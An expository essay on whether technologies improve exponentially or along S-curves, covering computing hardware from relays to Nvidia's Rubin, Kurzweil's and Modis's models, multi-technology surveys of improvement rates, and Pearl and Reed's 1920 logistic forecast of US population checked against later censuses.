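In a relay, an electromagnet moves a metal contact, which takes time. The Z3, a relay computer that Konrad Zuse finished in Berlin in 1941, managed only five to ten steps a second. Vacuum tubes switch faster because only electrons move. The American ENIAC of 1945 did 5,000 additions a second with about 18,000 tubes, but it drew about 150 kilowatts and its tubes kept burning out. Engineers made tubes smaller until they could shrink them no further. The transistor, which Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1947,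 does the same job inside a solid piece of semiconductor. IBM's transistorised 7090 of 1959 did 229,000 additions a second, but workers still had to wire its transistors together. The integrated circuit, or chip, invented in the late 1950s, puts the components and their wiring on one piece of silicon.

A successor can start out worse than the technology it will replace. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, carried out 60,000 instructions a second, fewer than IBM's 1959 machine, but it was a single chip and used only half a watt.

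Relays, tubes and transistors were all invented for uses other than computing. Relays came from the telegraph, tubes from radio, and the transistor from Bell Laboratories' search for a better amplifier for telephone lines. Each time computer builders needed a faster switch, another industry had already paid for that switch's early, unprofitable years, much as air forces at war paid for the jet engine. Chipmakers today cannot count on another industry to do the same for the transistor's successor.

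### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on the chips of the previous six years and found a nearly straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended the line to 1975, predicting that the number would double every year, from about 64 to about 65,000. That forecast came true. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years, and this became the usual form of Moore's law.

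The revised rate has held up well. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors. Rubin, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years.

Smaller transistors account for only part of this. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, Rubin consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The die area of Intel's leading processors also grew by about 7% a year until the late 1990s, doubling every ten years.

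### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

For thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster, and it did so without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

Here C is the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes per second. Each new generation of chips, about every two years, shrinks every dimension to about 0.7 of its previous size. The capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their previous values, and the transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast. The transistor's power is therefore 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. Twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

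The table shows how this works out for one generation, and what happens if the voltage stops falling.

| Factor per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Heat per unit area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

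The supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage. But a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. This happens because of the electrons' thermal energy, which does not decrease as transistors get smaller. By the early 2000s, leakage used a substantial part of a chip's power. Around the same time, according to Horowitz (2014), processors reached about 100 watts, the most heat that a cheap heatsink and a reasonably quiet fan could remove in an office.

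Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate they would now be around 7,000 gigahertz. But Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 to 6.2 in 2024, and they reach 6.2 only in short bursts.

Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This changed things for programmers, because additional cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Previously, doubling the transistors in a single core had made it about 1.4 times as fast, and higher clock speeds had added another factor of 1.4, so performance doubled every generation without anybody rewriting software. Without the increase in clock speed, a single core would take two generations to double its performance.

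The stall was hard to predict from past trends. Clock speeds had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, and picked up again in the 1990s after chipmakers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power when it isn't switching. Someone who remembered this could reasonably have expected speeds to recover again. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the AI research institute MIRI, notes that Kurzweil used the chip industry's 2002 projections to forecast clock speeds up to 2016, and that actual speeds fell well short of the forecast.

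In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger gave a better warning, based on physics. He told a conference that if trends continued, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as the surface of the sun by 2015. He was estimating the limit to growth, the size of the bottle in Bartlett's analogy, and was only about a year off.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in 2025. Its main version fits 1.15 times as many transistors into a given area of chip as TSMC's previous process, compared with 2 times per generation under Dennard scaling. TSMC promises a gain of about 20% for its next full step, planned for 2028. At 20% every three years, density takes about eleven years to double. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026)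 write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl", even though customers want more chips than the industry can make.

Transistors may have stopped getting cheaper over a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since TSMC's 28-nanometre process entered mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip company, reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Chips are cut from silicon discs called wafers, and Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs about 66% more than a 3-nanometre one. If that is right, and the newer process fits 15% more transistors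 into the same area, each transistor costs about 44% more. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), a consultancy's analysis, also concludes that the cost per transistor is now rising.

One unconvinced reader of the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that an Intel desktop processor from 2023 cost about the same after inflation as one from 2011 but had perhaps fourteen times as many transistors. Both claims could be true, because retail prices also cover design, software and profit, which can shrink as a share of the price, though not forever.

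Customers want computation, and its price is still falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which means doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses theoretical peak performance and covers only three years. Growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But a longer comparison gives the same doubling time. Nvidia's GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 had in 2016.

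These gains come increasingly from design. Rubin has about 62% more transistors than the GB300, yet Nvidia claims five times Blackwell's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which would mean about three times the speed per transistor. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits specialised design as well as better manufacturing.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time (years) |
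|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of PC processors | 1981–2000 | 2.2 |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors | 2004–2024 | 27 |
| Transistors on Nvidia's largest single die | 2012–2026 | 2.9 |
| TSMC's transistor density | 2025–2028 (planned) | 11 |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

Whether Moore's law is "dead" therefore depends on the measure. The steep curves at the lowest levels of chip technology have mostly flattened, but the measure buyers care about hasn't flattened yet.

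### How a series of S-curves makes an exponential

Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling r times as high as the last one's and reaches it T years later. If the first ceiling is K₀, the nth successor reaches K₀ · rⁿ after nT years. Writing t for the time gives n = t/T, so the envelope curve over the tops is

K(t) = K₀ · r^(t/T) = K₀ · e^((ln r / T) · t)

This is exponential growth at the rate ln r / T, which gives

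doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln r

The result does not depend on the shape of the individual curves, as long as each ceiling is higher than the last by the same factor and arrives after the same interval. In the twentieth century, computing speed rose by about fourteen powers of ten across five technologies. Each technology therefore lasted 20 years on average and improved speed about 630-fold, which gives a doubling time of just over two years under the formula.

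The next table uses r = 100 and T = 10 years, which gives a doubling time of 1.5 years. In the right-hand column, the third successor arrives ten years late and the later ones follow at the usual interval.

| Year | All successors on time | Third successor ten years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 40 | 100 million | 1 million |
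| 50 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| 60 | 1 trillion | 10 billion |

Performance doesn't improve between years 20 and 30, and afterwards it stays at a hundredth of what it would have been without the pause. Yet the average doubling time over the sixty years rises only from 1.5 to 1.8 years. A historian who drew a straight line through all sixty years on a logarithmic chart might hardly notice the pause. So a century of apparently steady growth doesn't rule out a ten-year wait for the next technology, which is a long time for anybody making plans.

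The derivation also assumes that successor technologies will arrive on schedule. It gives the growth rate if they do, but no reason to expect that they will.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to give such a reason. He agrees that Moore's law is an S-curve, as is every "paradigm", his word for a method of solving a problem. But he expects a new paradigm to take over whenever the old one reaches its limit, which would turn the separate S-curves into a continuing exponential. He says this had already happened at least four times in computing.

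Kurzweil explained the exponential growth of computing power as the result of feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so the more powerful computers are, the faster engineers learn to improve them. In his mathematical model, computing power is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He added that spending on computing also rises exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself increase. He believed the data also showed a rising growth rate, since computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

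One objection is that growth always runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. He replies that technology draws on human ingenuity and on its own accumulated tools, which are practically unlimited. He expects the limits of matter and energy to constrain growth only after this century.

The feedback is real, since nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand. But the model assumes that each addition to knowledge raises computing power by the same amount, however much engineers already know and however close they are to a physical limit. Because the model has no term for a ceiling, it can't be evidence that no ceiling exists. Clock speeds fit the model poorly, because engineers failed to raise them after 2004 despite having far better computers than the engineers who raised them in the 1990s.

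Kurzweil deserves credit for making forecasts that one can check:

- He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest. Transistor counts are still rising, although the fall in cost per transistor seems to have ended earlier than that.
- He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Manufacturers now build flash memory in hundreds of layers, but processors still have essentially one layer of transistors.
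- He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023.
- His formula implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025.

The third forecast was too optimistic. A thousand dollars in 2001 is worth about $1,850 today. At Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025, that buys about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or four times as many in 4-bit arithmetic. The forecast was 30 to 120 times higher. At the present doubling time, computing will reach the forecast level between about 2034 and 2037, over a decade late.

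The doubling time is more informative because it separates two claims that Kurzweil made together. Performance per dollar has kept growing exponentially in the 25 years since he wrote, even after Dennard scaling ended, but its growth has not accelerated. That figure now doubles every 1.7 years, more slowly than he thought it was doubling in 2001.

### Growth at three levels

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis give a more specific explanation, which also explains why computing differs from other technologies. They argue that computing needed exponential growth at three levels at once: chips, whole computer systems, and the people who buy them. If any level had lagged, it would have held back the others.

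One explanation for why chips kept improving is that they contain many identical parts. A chip with more transistors does more steps per second, and engineers can fit twice as many in the same area by shrinking each transistor's length and width by 30%. Cars have no comparable part that manufacturers could keep shrinking, and nobody knows how to make a car travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol.

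At the level of systems, the obvious obstacle to using many cores is work that has to happen in sequence. If a share p of a job is sequential and n cores divide up the rest, a rule named after the IBM designer Gene Amdahl gives

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

With p = 10%, 64 cores make the job only 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. This limit applies to a job of fixed size, but John Gustafson observed that people with more cores usually take on more data, and that the sequential part often stays the same size. The amount of work done in a given time then rises by a factor of p + (1 − p) · n, which is 57.7 for 64 cores. Web search and neural network training are largely jobs that grow this way.

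According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so each generation of chips needs a larger market to pay for it. Growing sales paid for better chips, which had new uses and attracted more buyers.

Denning and Lewis conclude that exponential growth is likely to continue for many more years, and their account fits the past well. 

The account is weaker as a forecast, because growth that depends on continued progress at three levels can fail at any of them. Between 2013 and 2024, for instance, the speed of the fastest supercomputers doubled only about every two years, much more slowly than before. Rock's law also cannot hold indefinitely. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a leading chip factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. If that price doubles every four years while the world economy grows by 3% a year, a single factory will cost as much as the world's entire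 annual output in about sixty years.

They also cite a calculation that components could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of the electron. That length is about a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom, so no component made of atoms could be nearly that small. The limit may be physically correct, but it is useless for forecasting how small components will get, just as orbital speed was useless for forecasting how fast aircraft would fly.

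### Modis's envelope S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, thinks the envelope levels off too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) responds to Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when technological change would become too fast for unaided humans to follow. "There are no exponentials", he writes, only S-curves in their early stages. He accepts that small S-curves follow one another, but argues that they add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

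His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both fit the pattern, but both had an evident limit from the start, set by the number of stable elements in one case and the size of Italy in the other. It is much less clear what the corresponding limit would be for computing.

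Modis offers a way to find one's place on the envelope without knowing its ceiling. In his model, the small S-curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. He calculates that if an industry's products start to replace one another three times as often as they used to, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil also noticed that paradigms were getting shorter, but he took it as proof of acceleration, so the same observation supports opposite forecasts depending on the model.

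The method did badly on one of Modis's own examples. Windows XP had lasted longer than any other version of Microsoft's operating system, so he placed it at the middle of the envelope and estimated that Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10 later went over six years without a successor, about a year longer than XP. Because a longer cycle may always follow the longest one so far, forecasters can identify the middle only in hindsight.

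His forecast for Moore's law is easier to judge. Moore expected about three more generations of chips, so Modis reasoned that transistor counts could rise at most eightfold, and he fitted an S-curve constrained to level off by the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest chip in late 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors. One of Rubin's two dies has 168 billion, 24 times as many. Modis used data on Intel's processors, but other processors have also passed his limit. The Intel chip he cited as evidence of a slowdown had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max laptop chip of 2023 has 92 billion.

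He was right that growth would slow, since the doubling time for a single die has lengthened from two years to nearly three. His ceiling was wrong because it came from the industry's expectations, which he built into the fit, and not from the logistic formula itself.

A simple extension of the envelope calculation shows why past successions are such a poor guide to the final ceiling. Suppose the first new technology improves performance 100-fold, and each later one brings a fixed percentage fewer doublings than the one before. Total growth can never exceed a factor of 10¹⁰ if each technology brings 20% fewer doublings, or 10⁴⁰ if each brings 5% fewer. After four successions, performance has risen 800,000-fold in the 20% case and 26-million-fold in the 5% case, compared with 100-million-fold if the number of doublings stays constant.

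If a successor is due every ten years, the 20% case would be about ten years behind schedule by then, and a careful observer would probably notice. The 5% case would be only about three years behind after forty years, a delay that is easy to miss when technologies arrive at irregular intervals. Computing's four successions can therefore be evidence against a nearby ceiling, but they cannot show whether a very distant one exists.

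## Surveys of many technologies

Possony and Pournelle claimed that *most* technologies improve along S-curves. Aircraft and computers are too few to test that claim, and they are famous partly because they grew so fast. A better test needs a larger sample, ideally one chosen without a particular curve in mind. Several researchers have measured many technologies, and much of the apparent disagreement among their results comes from differences in what they measured and which technologies they included.

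### Exponential growth until something stops it

In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) gathered 14 series, each covering between 17 and 520 years. He compiled nine from histories of technology and reference books such as the *Guinness Book of World Records*, and took the remaining five from other researchers. He measured the average exponential growth rate of each series. The table shows eight of them, with his rates converted into doubling times.

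| Technology | Measure | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 34 |
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 |
| Steam power plants | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 23 |
| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 23 |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 17 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 9 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 1.8 |
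| Computers | Bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 0.8 |

Lienhard concluded that a technology improves exponentially at a constant rate until a successor replaces it or further inventions can no longer improve it much. Steam power is his clearest example of a technology that reached the point where inventions could add little. Its thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that an engine turns into work, rose from about 0.6% in the early eighteenth century to 14% in 1843. If efficiency had followed a logistic curve, the 1843 engine would have been at least 14% below the early exponential trend, because efficiency cannot exceed 100%. It was about 14% above Lienhard's exponential line. Soon afterwards, efficiency fell well below the line, which would have passed 100% around 1911. The best engine he lists from the early twentieth century reached only 27%.

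His rule is difficult to refute because he applies it only while engineers want the improvement and only their ingenuity limits it. Aircraft speed had practically stopped rising by the time he wrote. His series ends in 1967, and he thought there was little motivation left to go faster, since starting, stopping and turning now determined how long a journey took. Diving depth had stopped increasing because Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh had already reached the deepest known point in the ocean in a diving vessel in 1960.

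The years since 1979 are a fairer test. Lienhard's land-speed series ends at 614 miles per hour in 1965. At his growth rate the record would now be about 2,200, but it has stood at 763 since 1997. Nobody has drilled deeper than the Soviet well on the Kola peninsula, which reached 12.3 kilometres in 1989. Proton energies in particle accelerators have risen about 200-fold since 1960, while his rate implied a rise of more than ten billion-fold. Chips did much better, although they too improved more slowly than in his data.

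### Diminishing returns to research

Richard Foster, a management consultant, argued in *Innovation* (1986) that managers should look at performance against research effort. Ayres (1987) reproduces two of Foster's cases in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, one of which concerns the cords that reinforce car tyres. The first $60 million of research on rayon cords improved them by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. The last $25 million produced about a nineteenth as many doublings of performance per dollar as the first $60 million. By then nylon cords were already better than rayon ones, and polyester was improving faster than either.

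The other case is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical made from either naphthalene or orthoxylene. Naphthalene gave better results at first, but orthoxylene had a higher theoretical yield. 100 kilograms of naphthalene can yield at most about 116 kilograms of product, and the same amount of orthoxylene about 140. These ceilings are easier to find than those of most technologies because one can calculate them from the weights of the molecules.

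A technology can show diminishing returns to research effort and still improve exponentially over time. Suppose performance grows with the square root of all the research done so far. Each additional dollar then buys less improvement than the one before. But if total research doubles every two years, performance still doubles every four, which is exponential growth. If the budget then stops growing, progress slows, which can produce an S-shape over time even though the technology has no ceiling.

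The best cost data Ayres could find come from a study of petrol refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the amount of petrol from a barrel of oil. Its successors of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop, and improved the petrol's performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. Ayres takes this as a dramatic rise in the cost of progress. But per doubling of performance, the 1936 process cost about as much as the 1922 one, and the 1942 process a little under twice as much.

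The quality of the petrol stopped improving after 1942, but refiners more than tripled the amount they produced per hour of labour between 1942 and 1955. The same technology had therefore levelled off on one measure while improving quickly on another.

### Breakthroughs and barriers

Ayres wanted to explain why progress in a field speeds up and then slows down. In his account, a cycle begins when somebody overcomes a long-standing barrier and makes a new range of inventions possible. Research becomes more productive at first, because the people who enter the field share knowledge and methods. Later they use up the best ideas, each improvement costs more than the last, and progress slows as the field approaches its next barrier. He notes that simple models of this lead to the logistic equation, but he cares little about the exact formula and regards the S-shape as only a fairly good description.

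Steel shows how the properties of matter can create a barrier, so that a furnace's usefulness could jump while its temperature rose quite smoothly. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100 °C, which furnaces could reach by the late Middle Ages, but making steel in bulk takes more than 1,540 °C. Raising a furnace from 1,500 to 1,550 °C was therefore far more useful than raising it from 1,300 to 1,350 °C or from 1,550 to 1,600 °C. In the 1850s Henry Bessemer crossed the threshold by blowing air through molten iron, so that the burning impurities heated it further. Cheap steel then led to skyscrapers, barbed wire and mass-produced cars.

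The invention that removes a barrier often comes from another field. Accurate clocks for ships needed good spring steel, which nobody could easily make until the 1740s. Ballooning is another example. Balloonists in Paris rose to 84 feet in October 1783 and to 9,000 feet by 1 December, and by 1804 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had reached about 23,000 feet. Almost sixty years later, in 1862, James Glaisher and Henry Coxwell reached roughly 30,000 feet, only about a third higher. The air at that height is too thin to keep people conscious for long, so, as Lienhard notes, balloonists needed breathing equipment to fly much higher. A balloon with a sealed cabin passed 50,000 feet in 1931, which shows that the earlier slowdown did not mark a ceiling for balloons.

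Ayres adds an economic reason for slow progress in old industries. Manufacturers of a standardised product own expensive machinery that can make nothing else, so switching to a better design would force them to write off the machinery.

This account explains past plateaus well but is less useful for recognising a current one. Ayres wrote in his 1987 report that chess computers were still much worse than the best human players and that their progress had slowed. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

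### Irregular steps and false plateaus

Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, found that firms could disagree about where the same technology levelled off. Some manufacturers abandoned ferrite recording heads for newer thin-film ones, while others kept raising storage densities with ferrite well beyond the point at which their rivals had switched. A firm whose progress flattens may therefore have reached the limits of its own efforts rather than those of the technology.

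In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies in four markets. A single S-curve fit most of them poorly. Performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them, but after almost 20 years a large improvement put them back in the lead.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. They then predicted the last five years of each series from the earlier data. Their own model, Step and Wait, represents progress as flat periods followed by jumps. The table shows the models' median errors when past performance was the only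 input. The errors appear to be in natural logarithms, and the last column converts them on that assumption.

| Forecasting method | Median error | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |

Predicting no change worked better than any of the smooth curves. The best product on sale changes only when somebody launches a better one, so data of this kind always come in steps, which makes the result less surprising. Five years is also a short time for some of these technologies. Incandescent lamps averaged almost 20 years between improvements. The best-performing model was the researchers' own, which is a reason for some caution.

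The logistic curve's advantage over the exponential was not robust either. When Sood and colleagues gave the models more information, such as the year a technology entered the market and the number of its rivals, the two had nearly equal errors of 0.31 and 0.30.

The same data contradict Lienhard's calculation that devices invented in 1979 should double in quality every five or six months. He had noticed that newer technologies improved faster than older ones. Sood and colleagues found this too, but the rates were much slower than he had calculated. Of the ten technologies in their sample that entered the market in 1979 or later, wireless data transfer improved fastest, doubling about every 14 months. Six of the ten took more than three years to double.

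### Costs and cumulative production

Studies of cost often use a third horizontal axis, cumulative production, which is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell as manufacturers gained experience. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs. Later researchers applied his idea to technologies in general, as Wright's law:

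cost = c₁ · Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b = 0.32, the cost falls 20% per doubling.

If cumulative production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially too. If sales stop growing, cumulative production still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The next table assumes that costs start at 100 and fall 20% with each doubling. In the middle column, cumulative production doubles every two years throughout. In the right-hand column, yearly production stays constant from year 10.

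| Year | Cost if production keeps growing | Cost if yearly production levels off in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 33 | 33 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 17 |

Both columns follow Wright's law exactly. The market in the right-hand column has stopped growing, and that alone makes the technology look as if it is running out of improvements when plotted against time.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013, using data on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main result, that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law, here meaning any exponential improvement over time, was "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This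 would be expected if production of most of these technologies was growing exponentially, because the two laws then make the same prediction.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested exponential forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly pretended not to know the later data, made a forecast from the earlier data and compared it with what happened. Their model is

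y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The model has no ceiling. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so the range of likely outcomes widens with every year of the forecast. After allowing for shocks in one year to carry over partly into the next, they found that the actual errors matched the range the model predicted.

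The average rate of cost change differs widely between technologies. After inflation, coal cost about as much in the early twenty-first century as it did in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose two- or threefold, while the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. Some trends in the data broke, but Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

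This is good evidence that past rates of improvement help predict future ones. It is much weaker evidence against S-curves, because neither Nagy's group nor Farmer and Lafond tested a logistic curve against the exponential. Even if they had, the two curves would often have been hard to tell apart over the short periods in their data.

### Adoption and performance

The evidence for S-curves is much stronger for adoption, the share of possible users who have a technology, than for performance. Unlike performance, adoption always has a known ceiling, and it speeds up at first because people copy one another. *Increasing Technological Literacy through Improved Understanding of Technology Emergence and Diffusion* (Walk, 2010) gives examples such as cars replacing horses and latex paint replacing oil-based paint, as well as a computer virus that spread along a logistic curve.

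Forecasters often check for logistic growth with a method that John Fisher and Robert Pry developed. If F is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the logistic formula gives

F / (1 − F) = e^(rt) / A

The left side plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One can calculate F directly for adoption, but for performance one must first assume a ceiling. Walk fitted a logistic curve to lamp efficiency and got a ceiling of 200 lumens per watt, about half of what he gives as the theoretical maximum for known types of LED. The best lamp in his data, at 160 lumens per watt in 2007, had reached 80% of the fitted ceiling but only about 40% of the theoretical maximum. In 2014 the LED maker Cree reported 303 lumens per watt in its laboratory.

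The two kinds of curve affect each other. In *Technological Shift*, Robinson (1979) modelled a new product competing with an old one, with the cost of each falling as its cumulative output grows. Because little of the new product has been made, its cumulative output doubles quickly, its cost drops and it takes customers from its rival. As it matures, the cost reductions become smaller and its market share levels off. A full market can therefore slow technical progress, as in the right-hand column of the cost table. But it doesn't set a ceiling on performance, because people may keep replacing the phones they own with better ones.

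### Selection and the base rate

None of these researchers chose technologies at random, and their selection rules explain much of what they found. Lienhard measured growth only while a technology was improving, and called the technology complete after that. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they dropped those whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall. Both rules favour exponentials. Foster wanted to warn managers about old technologies that were losing to new ones, so most of his cases had already flattened.

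Short records add to the bias. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 data points. If costs fall by 10% a year, they halve 2.3 times in 15 years. A logistic curve doubles about that many times as it rises from 2% to 10% of its ceiling, and over that range it is at most 10% below an exponential. A sample of young technologies could therefore consist entirely of S-curves and still look exponential.

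The answer also depends on what counts as one technology. Lienhard treated electrical and atomic clocks as replacements for the mechanical clock, so he counted its improvement as ending in the 1920s. If he had measured timekeeping in general, he would have found enormous further gains. Narrow definitions produce a series of plateaus from advances that, measured together, may form an envelope curve with no plateau.

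The evidence doesn't show what share of technologies follow S-curves, and "most" is a guess if it refers to the logistic curve or anything close to it. There is fairly good reason to expect that a narrowly defined technology will eventually stop improving exponentially. Of the eight series in Lienhard's table, all but computers have since stopped growing or fallen far below their old growth rates. But their exponential phases had lasted anywhere from a few decades to five centuries, and several ended abruptly, so the base rate gives almost no help in predicting when a technology's exponential improvement will end.

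## Forecasts of ceilings: population, solar power and the age of a trend

A forecaster who expects growth to follow an S-curve still has to estimate the ceiling. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University estimated one for the population of the United States. The census, taken every ten years, now provides a century of results to compare with their estimate.

### Pearl and Reed's population curve

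The logistic curve comes from the study of populations. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst named it in 1845. He had noticed that the American population was multiplying by about 2.1 every 25 years, and he expected growth to slow once settlers had taken the good land. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, recounts that scholars forgot Verhulst's work for some eighty years. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, arrived at the same formula independently. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its size and to the area's unused capacity to support people.

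They fitted the formula to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. In the notation they soon adopted, the result was

P(t) = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · e^(−0.03133t))

P is the population in millions and t is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is about 197 million. The inflection point comes when the second term in the denominator equals 1, at t = ln 67.32 / 0.03133, or about 134. That is 1914, when the curve reaches 99 million. The last count they used, 92 million in 1910, was 47% of their ceiling.

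Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with three new censuses and then fitted a second curve to data that included them. The table shows both curves and the census counts up to 2020, in millions of people.

| Year | First curve (data to 1910) | Second curve (data to 1940) | Census | Error of first curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 | +1.6% |
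| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 | −1.7% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 | −23% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 331.4 | −43% |

The counts from 1950 onwards come from the State of Wyoming's *U.S. Decennial Census Population*. They include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

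For forty years the first curve was never off by more than 4%. But according to the yearly estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Population*, the population passed the curve's supposed maximum between July 1966 and July 1967. By 2020 it was 68% above that maximum.

The second curve was fitted to thirty more years of data but gave a worse forecast. Population growth had slowed sharply in the 1930s, which lowered the estimated ceiling to 184 million and moved the inflection point back to about 1910. The population had passed that ceiling by July 1962. Pearl and his colleagues noted that both curves fitted the sixteen census counts very well. They couldn't tell which would forecast better and hoped to report on the question in 1950.

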